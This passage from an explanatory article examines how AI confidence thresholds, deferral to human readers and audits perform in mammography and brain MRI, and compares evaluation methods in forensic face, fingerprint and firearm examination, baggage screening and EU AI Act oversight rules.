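| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |

The trial mainly tested whether AI would lead to more interval cancers, and the researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of less than 20%. The ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met its goal. The headline claim that AI "cuts" interval cancers by 12% goes too far, because the confidence interval includes an increase of 18%. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* summarises earlier results, which showed 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers found at screening.

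At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial didn't test whether it is safe to leave confident cases to a model. A risk score also doesn't measure its own reliability for a particular image. Suppose 3 in 1,000 women with a score of 4 have cancer. The group could include women whose mammograms are plainly normal and others with dense tissue that could hide a tumour. The score can be right for the group but much less informative about the women with dense tissue. In the Dutch study, dense breasts were more common among the uncertain cases.

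The distinction isn't absolute, since Verboom's best measure was calculated from a probability. The main difference is that MASAI had radiologists give extra attention to the women most likely to have cancer, while the Dutch rule had them give it to those about whom the AI was least sure.

### Newer tests in mammography

A Spanish study of 31,301 women, published in March 2026, routed mammograms by risk, as MASAI did, but went further by leaving some unread. Allegretto describes it in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The AI cleared the women it rated as low risk, and two radiologists read the other mammograms with its help. The radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 and recalls from 4.8% to 5.5%. These figures reflect what the radiologists found with AI support. A cancer in a woman the AI cleared would normally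 be found only later, so interval cancers in that group would be the best test of whether clearing them was safe.

At the RSNA radiology conference that ended on 3 December 2026, Kim, Kim, Bahl and Do presented a system that shows when it is uncertain. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes the system's three zones. Positive predictions are reliable in the rule-in zone, and negative predictions are reliable in the rule-out zone. In the uncertain zone, the system suggests that radiologists rely on their own judgment. Radiologists still read every case, so the system guides how much they rely on AI but does not reduce their work.

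Average sensitivity was 61.7% for radiologists alone, 73.3% with standard AI and 95% with the new system (Hall's summary gives 93%). The share of negative answers that were correct was 66.4%, 71.1% and 94.6%, respectively. These percentages imply that cancer was far more common in the test than in screening, since a reader who calls everyone healthy is right 99.1% of the time when 9 in 1,000 women have cancer. Specificity and AUC did not differ significantly from unassisted reading, and Bahl called for larger reader studies. The new system is promising as a way to limit automation bias, but the result doesn't show that images in the rule-out zone could go unread.

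### When no threshold is good enough

General models that state their confidence as a number have done much worse than the mammography systems, which calculated their scores from specialised models. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 3,888 slices from brain MRI scans. The models were asked whether each slice showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. About a third of the slices came from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and the rest came from healthy volunteers.

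The researchers tried every possible confidence threshold on the patients' slices. Even though they chose the thresholds after seeing the results, none brought the error rate of any model's remaining answers down to 5%. With errors of up to 10% allowed, they could keep Gemma-4-12B's answers for 24.4% of the slices, and no more than 2.5% for any other model. Recalibrating the confidence would not have helped, because it leaves the slices in the same order of confidence.

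The models' confidence depended more on which answer they gave than on whether it was right. Gemma's average confidence was 97% for both correct and mistaken "yes" answers, and about 91% for both correct and mistaken "no" answers. A confidence threshold therefore mostly selected its "yes" answers. With an error limit of 20%, accepting every "yes" regardless of confidence kept 51.9% of the patients' slices, while the best confidence threshold kept 48.3%. Researchers should run this comparison in any study of deferral to check whether a confidence threshold does better than the answer alone.

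Some of the apparent errors may be due to the reference standard. Experts had outlined the abnormalities using several kinds of MRI, but a model saw only one slice of one kind, and the abnormality may not have been visible on it. But when Sabbaghziarani and colleagues kept only large lesions and slices well away from any lesion, the four models they retested still had no usable threshold at 5%. All eight models were fairly small, so larger ones may do better. The study tested only stated confidence, and the researchers cite work in which probabilities taken from inside a model were more useful.

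### Confident errors that nobody sees

No threshold can catch an error that the model makes with full confidence, and a hospital may not notice the error because nobody reads the images the model is confident about. As described in the previous sections, models can be as confident on images that experts disagree about as on images they agree about. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lopez, Shamout and Rudner (2026) found that models combining several kinds of patient data gave high uncertainty to correct answers and low uncertainty to wrong ones, particularly for less common conditions, and that average scores could hide this.

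The basic check is a random audit of the cases the model decided without a human reader. Radiologists read them without seeing the model's answer, and a better test settles any disagreement. If an audit of 300 cases finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 1% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases). The hospital should count "yes" and "no" answers separately and draw extra cases from rare conditions.

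A random audit is unlikely to find very rare errors. In the Dutch test group, the AI would have decided about 7,900 examinations, including the one missed cancer. A random audit of 5% would have had a 5% chance of including that case, and even then the auditor might have agreed with the first radiologist that the mammogram was normal. Screening programmes therefore also need to follow up the women the AI cleared and count their interval cancers.

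### Thresholds that stop working

A threshold can fail when the share of abnormal images changes, even if the model stays the same. In the brain MRI study, 70% of the patients' slices showed an abnormality, and 17% of Gemma's "yes" answers were wrong. If only 10% of the slices had shown one, the same sensitivity and specificity would have made 81% of those answers wrong. Testing only on healthy people can also mislead. InternVL2.5 met the 5% limit on the volunteers without deferring anything, but it missed more than half of the abnormal slices from patients.

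Hospitals can watch for such changes by tracking the weekly share of cases deferred and the weekly share of "yes" answers, separately for each scanner and clinic. In the example, Gemma's "yes" answers would fall from 52% of slices to 33%. If a model usually defers 62% of 1,000 weekly examinations, the weekly figure will rarely fall outside 59% to 65% by chance. A model can become less accurate while these shares stay stable, so the audit has to continue.

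Running the model on a fixed set of old images will show the effects of a software update, but not those of a new scanner. When the scanner changes, people should read all its images until there are enough to reset the threshold and test it. Shafie and colleagues did something similar with models trained on American and Australian mammograms. They set new thresholds on a fifth of the cases in the Canadian dataset and tested them on the rest. The model designed for dismissal reached the 98% target, but the ordinary one did not, so a threshold set on local cases still needs to be tested on other local cases. Tang and Chen point out that statistical guarantees don't remove this need, because the guarantees weaken when patients or equipment change.

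### Deferred cases that people cannot settle either

Deferral helps only if the person who receives the case can do better than the model. In the Dutch study, radiologists caught more cancers than the AI in the uncertain group at the same specificity. But if an image doesn't contain the answer, the radiologist may only be able to guess too.

A hospital can have two more radiologists independently read a random sample of deferred cases and count how often they disagree. It should also record the model's answers on deferred cases, even if the readers never see them, and compare the readers' and the model's answers with the results of later tests. If the readers are no more accurate than the model, these patients need another test, such as ultrasound or CT.

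### A worklist of hard cases

When the model handles the easy images, radiologists are left with the hard ones. Suppose a list of 1,000 mammograms has 381 easy ones that take 30 seconds each and 619 hard ones that take a minute each. Removing the easy ones cuts the number of mammograms by 38% but the reading time by only about 24%. Verboom and colleagues reported a 38% reduction in examinations but did not measure reading time, which may have fallen by less.

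A harder list may also change how people read. They could tire sooner, or recall more women because suspicious images have become normal to them. A screening programme can check whether the remaining work has become harder to do well by tracking reading time per case, recall rates and, where outcomes are available, accuracy at the beginning and end of a session, and comparing these with figures from before the change.

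Hospitals can mix the audit cases into the ordinary worklist without marking them. Radiologists then see some easier images again, and they read the audited cases with the same care as the others. However, auditing reduces the amount of work the model saves. If the model handles 38% of examinations alone and the hospital audits one in ten of those, radiologists will read about 66% of the total instead of 62%.

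## Applying the methods in forensics, security screening and other visual work

Reader studies suit any job in which people judge images, provided researchers can find out which answers are right. Forensic scientists have an advantage over radiologists because they can make their own test cases. If they photograph one person twice or fire two bullets from one gun, they know the correct answer for certain. They rarely know it in casework. Examiners also often decline to answer in casework, and researchers have long disagreed about how to score those responses.

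### Comparing faces

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) tested 184 people and four algorithms on 20 pairs of photographs, 12 of the same person and eight of different people. People rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person), and the algorithms computed similarity scores. The ratings and the scores both run from "different people" to "same person", so an AUC can be computed from either without conversion.

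| Readers | Number | Median AUC | Algorithm with the closest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 0.96 (2017) |
| Facial reviewers, trained for quicker checks | 30 | 0.87 | 0.85 (2017) |
| Superrecognizers, with unusual natural ability | 13 | 0.83 | 0.85 (2017) |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 0.76 (2016) |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | 0.68 (2015) |

The students answered in one session, while everyone else had three months, so the differences partly reflect working conditions.

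The researchers also rescaled each algorithm's scores to match the human scale and averaged them with one person's ratings. An examiner combined with the best algorithm had a median AUC of 1.0, higher than two examiners combined. Adding the 2015 algorithm to an examiner did not improve performance.

The test was small, with only 12 matching and 8 non-matching pairs. Comparing each matching pair with each non-matching pair gives 96 comparisons, of which the best algorithm got 92 right and the median examiner about 89. The statistical tests allowed for differences between people but treated the 20 pairs as fixed, so the results may not hold for other faces. The researchers had also chosen pairs that earlier algorithms, students or examiners found difficult, which can favour people or algorithms that did not make the same mistakes.

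Examiners rarely made confident mistakes. They gave +3 in about four of 456 judgments (0.9%) of pairs that showed different people. A court would want to know a different figure, the share of +3 ratings that were wrong. People can also mean different things by the same rating. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners used the whole scale, while superrecognizers' ratings clustered near the confident ends.

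Later work shows that adding a person can make an algorithm's results worse. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) combined an algorithm's scores with the ratings of each of 73 people on another test of 84 pairs. The algorithm's AUC was 0.947 alone and averaged 0.962 with a person, but about a quarter of the combinations did worse than the algorithm alone. Adding a person generally helped only if that person's AUC was within 0.092 of the algorithm's. The limit was 0.188 on the 2018 test with a different algorithm, so a police laboratory would need to find its own limit and check it on separate cases.

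The 0.947 came from the 2015 algorithm, which had scored only 0.68 on the 2018 pairs. An AUC therefore means little without a description of how the researchers chose the cases.

In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, examiners scored 91.0% on a professional proficiency test, superrecognizers 88.0% and neural networks 87.6%. These differences could be due to chance. Forensic laboratories working as groups scored 97.4%. The 2025 paper notes that algorithms often perform at or near the top of the human range, even with identical twins. But the algorithms it tested date from 2015 and 2017, so its limits for useful teamwork may not apply to 2026 systems.

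A passport office may search a large database for a face and ask a person to check the list of lookalikes. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested this task in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* and found that people made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Algorithms have improved since then, but a better algorithm may also find closer lookalikes, which would not make the person's task easier.

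### Fingerprints, bullets and "inconclusive"

A black-box study gives examiners pairs of fingerprints or bullets whose source the researchers know, and records their conclusions but not their reasoning. Examiners can answer "identification" (same source), "exclusion" (different sources) or "inconclusive". In a study by the Ames Laboratory and the FBI, Chumbley, Morris and colleagues (2021) tested 173 firearms examiners. The false-positive rate was 0.656% for bullets and 0.933% for cartridge cases.

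Such low rates depend on how researchers count inconclusive answers. Suppose an examiner makes 100 decisions, of which 65 are right, 5 are wrong and 30 are inconclusive. A more cautious colleague gives the same answers, except that she calls 18 of the right ones and 2 of the wrong ones inconclusive.

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Examiner's error rate | Cautious colleague's error rate |
|---|---|---|
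| Drop them | 5/70 = 7.1% | 3/50 = 6% |
| Count them as correct | 5/100 = 5% | 3/100 = 3% |
| Count them as errors | 35/100 = 35% | 53/100 = 53% |

The colleague looks better under two of the three rules, despite giving 18 fewer right answers.

*A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025) applied these rules to a 2011 fingerprint study with 169 examiners and to the bullet comparisons from the Ames and FBI study. The published rates in both studies counted inconclusive answers as correct.

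| Pairs | Dropped | Counted as correct | Counted as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, different sources | 0.2% | 0.1% | 21% |
| Fingerprints, same source | 14.2% | 7.5% | 55% |
| Bullets, different guns | 1.8% | 0.8% | 58% |
| Bullets, same gun | 4.6% | 3.6% | 25% |

The bullet figures leave out examiners who never excluded a match on the basis of fine marks. Some laboratories forbid such exclusions unless the examiner has access to the gun. When the omitted examiners compared bullets from different guns, their only conclusive answers were mistakes. Dropping their inconclusive answers therefore gives an error rate of 100%, while counting those answers as correct gives 0.4%.

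Defenders of the usual practice say that an inconclusive answer is not a false claim and may be the best answer for a smudged print. The statistician Maria Cuellar disagrees, and in Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) she compares the practice to a student who writes "inconclusive" in an exam and expects full marks.

Each argument fits some cases. If every examiner finds a print inconclusive, the print is probably to blame, but if only one does, the examiner probably is. Luby and Kadane therefore measure how much the rate of inconclusive answers varies between examiners and between items, and calculate

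examiners' share = examiner variance / (examiner variance + item variance)

The share of "inconclusive" answers attributed to examiners rather than items is 1 if two of eight examiners always answer "inconclusive" and the others never do, and 0 if everyone answers "inconclusive" on the same item and on no others. After adjusting for which examiners saw which items, the share was 20% for fingerprints from different sources and 87% for bullets from different guns. Counting that share of the inconclusive answers as errors raises the failure rate from 0.1% to 4.2% for fingerprints and from 0.8% to 50.7% for bullets.

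This method is useful for finding out why examiners decline to answer, but 50.7% is not the rate at which they give wrong answers. The method can count an examiner as failing for following a strict laboratory policy. It would also miss excessive caution that all examiners share, because it would attribute their inconclusive answers to the items.

An inconclusive answer can also be evidence for or against a match. In the fingerprint study, examiners failed to reach a conclusion 2.2 times as often when the prints came from the same source as when they came from different sources. In the bullet study, they did so a third as often when the bullets came from the same gun. If the probability of a match was 50% beforehand, an inconclusive answer would raise it to about 69% for the fingerprints and lower it to about 25% for the bullets. These ratios may not apply to casework, because they depend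 on the choice of items and on laboratory policy. They don't depend on the share of matching pairs, which ranged from 17% of items in the bullet study to 70% in the fingerprint study.

### Do examiners answer differently in a test?

Black-box studies rely on volunteers who know they are being tested. According to Undark, examiners called about 20% of routine cases inconclusive in a 2022 survey, but more than 50% in earlier studies. The studies may also have contained harder cases.

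The Houston Forensic Science Center slipped test items into routine work, but examiners sometimes recognised them, in one case because the gun smelled too old. A 2025 paper on the Houston data reported that examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they had spotted a test. This could mean that examiners avoid risky answers in tests, which would make published error rates too low. But only 3 of 11 examiners spotted the tests of each type, and Undark reported in March 2026 that the journal was investigating concerns about the paper.

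These studies have other weaknesses besides inconclusive answers. *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024) reviews their design and statistics and finds problems in all of them. The low published error rates are therefore a weak basis for telling a jury that examiners are almost never wrong, although the debate doesn't show that examiners usually make mistakes.

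### Scoring a model that declines to answer

A model that answers 70 of 100 questions, gets 5 of them wrong and declines the other 30 has the same three possible error rates as the first examiner. In the terms used for deferral, it keeps 70% of cases, with an error rate of 7.1% on those and a generalized risk of 5%. The remaining rate, 35%, is the share of all cases that it gets wrong or declines.

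*Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026) gives a small example from software security. The researchers checked whether a language model's answers cited only code that it had seen. When prompted for concise answers, the model cited nothing in 8 of 80 samples. It scored 0.72 with those samples excluded and 0.65 with them counted as failures.

Penalizing inconclusive answers makes the comparison fairer. If a wrong answer loses 1 point and an inconclusive answer loses *c*, a reader who is right with probability *p* expects to lose 1 − *p* by answering, so answering is better when *p* is greater than 1 − *c*. With *c* at 0.2, the reader should answer only when more than 80% sure. The first examiner then loses 5 + 30 × 0.2 = 11 points and the cautious colleague loses 3 + 50 × 0.2 = 13. With *c* at 0.05, the colleague does better, losing 5.5 points against 6.5. The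 penalty should reflect the consequences of an inconclusive answer, such as the extra work of sending the case to another examiner.

Researchers can also ask for a probability on every case, including those the reader would decline. They can then calculate the AUC and calibration on all cases and try different thresholds later. If they record only "inconclusive", they can't tell a reader who leaned towards a match from one who leaned the other way.

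### Planted threats in baggage screening

Airports test their screeners with threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener then finds out whether the threat was planted. The reference standard for these images is certain, so no expert panel is needed. It is less certain for ordinary bags, because a bag containing a real threat that everyone missed would count as harmless.

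Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) studied an airport in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* and found that its screeners detected 88% of the planted threats. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who miss too many planted threats to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

The images must look real for this to be a good test, because screeners may otherwise learn to spot the insertion instead of the weapon. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, 34% appeared to have a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats placed among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats placed in bags.

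An AI model could detect weapons digitally inserted into images by picking up traces of the editing that people can't see. Researchers can check for this by using the same software to insert harmless objects, such as hairdryers. If the model is also confident that these are threats, a high score on inserted weapons is weak evidence that it can detect real ones.

Planted images also make threats less rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a mock baggage task in which people's miss rate was four times as high when targets appeared in 1% of images as when they appeared in 50%. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people searching for rare targets miss more of them and raise fewer false alarms. This suggests a stricter threshold, as in the VIPER mammography study, but they also look at fewer objects, so they miss some threats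 because they never look at them. Planting more images is not always the best remedy. In breast screening, it did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each case.

As with rare diseases, the effect on calibration is much larger. Suppose a model flags 88% of threats and 5% of harmless bags. If 1 bag in 50 contains a planted threat, about 26% of its alarms are correct. If 1 bag in a million contains a real threat and none contains a planted one, only about 1 alarm in 57,000 is correct. A probability calibrated on planted images would greatly overstate the chance of a real threat, although it could still help screeners decide which bags to search first.

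### How the domains compare

Researchers cannot plant images with known correct answers when the question is what emotion a face expresses, as with the FER+ photographs. If they photographed actors told to look angry, they would learn only what the actors were trying to express.

| Task | Can researchers learn the truth? | Can they recruit expert readers? | How rare is the target? | Cost of a confident mistake |
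|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Often, from a biopsy or follow-up | Yes, but their time is expensive | 3 or 4 cancers per 1,000 women in North America | A missed cancer or an unnecessary biopsy |
| Face identification | Yes in tests, but often not in casework | Yes, but there are few trained examiners | Varies, though most people in a database search are not the person sought | A false accusation or an undetected impostor |
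| Fingerprints and firearms | Yes in tests, but rarely in casework | Yes, but volunteers may not be typical | Unknown in casework | A wrongful conviction or a lost lead |
| Baggage screening | Yes for planted threats and searched bags, but rarely for cleared bags | Yes, during routine work | Real threats are extremely rare | A weapon on board or an unnecessary search |
| Emotion in a face | No agreed way | There is no clear test of who is an expert | Depends on the emotion | Depends on the use |

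The breast cancer rate comes from *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

The AUC carries over most easily, because it requires only ratings and known answers. Calibration is harder to transfer to forensic casework, where nobody knows how many comparisons are true matches. A laboratory can instead report how much more often a rating occurs for matching pairs than for non-matching ones, as with the inconclusive answers above. Audits also differ by domain, since an airport can search a random sample of cleared bags, but a crime laboratory usually can't verify who fired the gun.

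### What EU law asks of human overseers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, and emotion recognition as high-risk uses. As adopted, Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system.

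Nobody may act on a match from remote biometric identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them:

- **2 December 2027** for the listed high-risk uses, including remote biometric identification and emotion recognition
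- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, including many medical devices
- **2 August 2030** for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already in use before the relevant date above

Other systems already in use come under the rules only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Airport security equipment falls under separate aviation law, and the Act requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for AI in that equipment.

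A second confirmation adds little if both people make the same mistakes. According to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, the average person makes errors in 10–30% of comparisons between unfamiliar faces. Suppose each overseer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. Both will confirm 4% of them if their errors are independent, but 20% if they make the same errors. Each should therefore record a decision before seeing the system's confidence score or the other's answer.

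Article 14 does not set a maximum error rate for the overseers or require a test of whether the system's confidence is calibrated. A police force could test its overseers by mixing known false matches into their work, much as airports test their screeners. If it planted 60 and the two overseers never both confirmed the same one, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of such errors would be about 5%.
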